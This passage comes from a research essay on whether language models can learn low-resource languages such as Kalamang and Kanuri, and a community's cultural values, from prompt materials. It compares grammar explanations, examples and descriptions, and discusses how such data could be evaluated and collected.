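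Two other studies from 2026 show that models can use explanations under favourable conditions. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, invented pairs of languages that no model could have seen before. The prompt contained a complete set of rules and vocabulary but no example translations. GPT-5 was almost perfect on short sentences with the smallest sets of rules, but its accuracy fell sharply as the sets grew toward the several thousand rules a human language would need. Its most common errors included picking the wrong word from the vocabulary and leaving words untranslated. Changing the word order had almost no effect. Petty and colleagues regard the results as an upper limit on one part of the task, because their rules have none of the ambiguity of a real grammar.

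*Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of explaining grammar in prompts for translating from Xibe, spoken in northwest China, and Chintang, spoken in Nepal. One prompt listed the grammar rules relevant to a sentence. The other worked through the sentence step by step, applying each rule where it belonged and leaving blanks for the model to fill in with meanings. The step-by-step version improved the translations for most models, by up to 11.9 chrF points for Chintang and by less for Xibe.

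Unlike the other prompt, the step-by-step prompt included information about how the words in the sentence relate to each other, taken from linguists' annotations, although Pei and colleagues describe the two prompts as containing the same linguistic information. When the researchers trained models to write such analyses, the models learned the format but made many errors, and the gains were smaller and less consistent. So the models benefited more when someone else had already worked out how the rules applied, which is much of the difficulty with a new sentence.

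### From sentences to values

The Kalamang results are the clearest evidence in this area that a prompt can supply something the training text lacked. GPT-4.1's score of 17.4 without materials suggests that it had learned very little Kalamang, although the grammar book is freely available online and newer models may have read it. GPT-5's results on invented languages avoid this problem of prior exposure. In both cases the model still had a great deal of relevant knowledge from training, such as English and a general idea of how languages work.

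A value is in some ways easier to supply than a language. The sentence about the valley's tools is in plain English, so a model needs no new vocabulary to understand it. Translating Kalamang requires knowing words such as "bal", which means "dog", and the book's sentences and word pairs contain far more of this vocabulary than its explanations do. Much of the advantage of examples may come from that vocabulary, so it is risky to conclude from Kalamang that examples also teach values better than descriptions do. A description of someone's values doesn't leave out words the model needs, and in the direct comparison by Abels and colleagues, descriptions did better than examples. However, their examples were survey answers, each of which shows a single choice and nothing about the situation behind it.

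How closely the material matches the question probably matters more. Shaw and colleagues ran a further test on Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers around Lake Chad but little text online. On long, realistic sentences built from dictionary words, GPT-4.1 scored 13.6 with no materials and 19.2 with a dictionary and 2,001 sentence pairs from a grammar book, a much smaller gain than for Kalamang. On simple sentences from a language course, it scored 32.6 with sentence pairs. Choenni and Shutova's demonstrations also worked best when they resembled the test question. Cases about funerals in the valley may therefore help little with a question about weddings there.

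Translations are also easier to check than values, but harder than the scores make it seem, because native speakers of Kanuri disagreed about which translation sounded most natural. In blind comparisons, they and an English speaker usually preferred a native speaker's translation to the model's. On a scale where 100 means the judges chose the two equally often, the model's translations based on sentence pairs scored 29 for meaning and 15 for fluency. A linguist working from the grammar and a dictionary scored about the same, with 27 and 12.

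Kanuri speakers would presumably agree that a sentence about a toad shouldn't be translated as one about a tobacco flower, but two people from the valley may give opposite answers about whether a promise to a dead man outweighs the nine days, and neither is mistaken. If the prompt includes an example of each answer, a model could treat the disagreement as noise and follow whichever example looks more like the user's case. It would do better to say that people there differ, but rewarding it for a high chrF score or for matching the majority answer wouldn't teach it to do so. The reward training that worked for Kalamang needs a reference answer, and Zhang, Xu and Zhang found that training on survey answers made models more accurate but less varied.

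None of these studies includes a cultural counterpart of the Kalamang test. Researchers would choose a community whose norms are barely documented and give a model the country label, a member's description of the norms, a set of real cases, or the description and cases together. Members of the community would judge the model's answers to new questions, some close to the cases and some far from them, and the researchers would record where the judges disagreed.

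### Who records the examples

The Kalamang test was possible because a linguist, Eline Visser, had already written the grammar and compiled a dictionary. Aycock and colleagues count more than 3,000 translated sentences in the available material, and say that thousands of languages have no more than this. Even so, over half of the world's languages have both a grammar and a dictionary, and according to Shaw and colleagues, 1,904 have a detailed grammar of at least 300 pages. The nearest equivalents for values are international surveys, which cover far fewer groups. The WVS round that Choenni and Shutova used covered 57 countries, and a national sample provides little information about any one small community within a country.

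A community might not need a survey of that size. When Abels and colleagues added respondents, the error fell quickly with the first few and then levelled off. But those respondents had all answered ten questions that social scientists had refined over decades, whereas for an oral practice somebody first has to find out what to ask.

Cases are also harder to collect than sentences. A linguist can ask a speaker for a sentence at any time, but a dispute over a dead man's ladder may come up once in ten years. Residents may mostly remember the cases that caused trouble, which would make the custom look more contested than it is. If only the eldest brothers agree to talk, the examples will reflect only their view of who can grant an exception.
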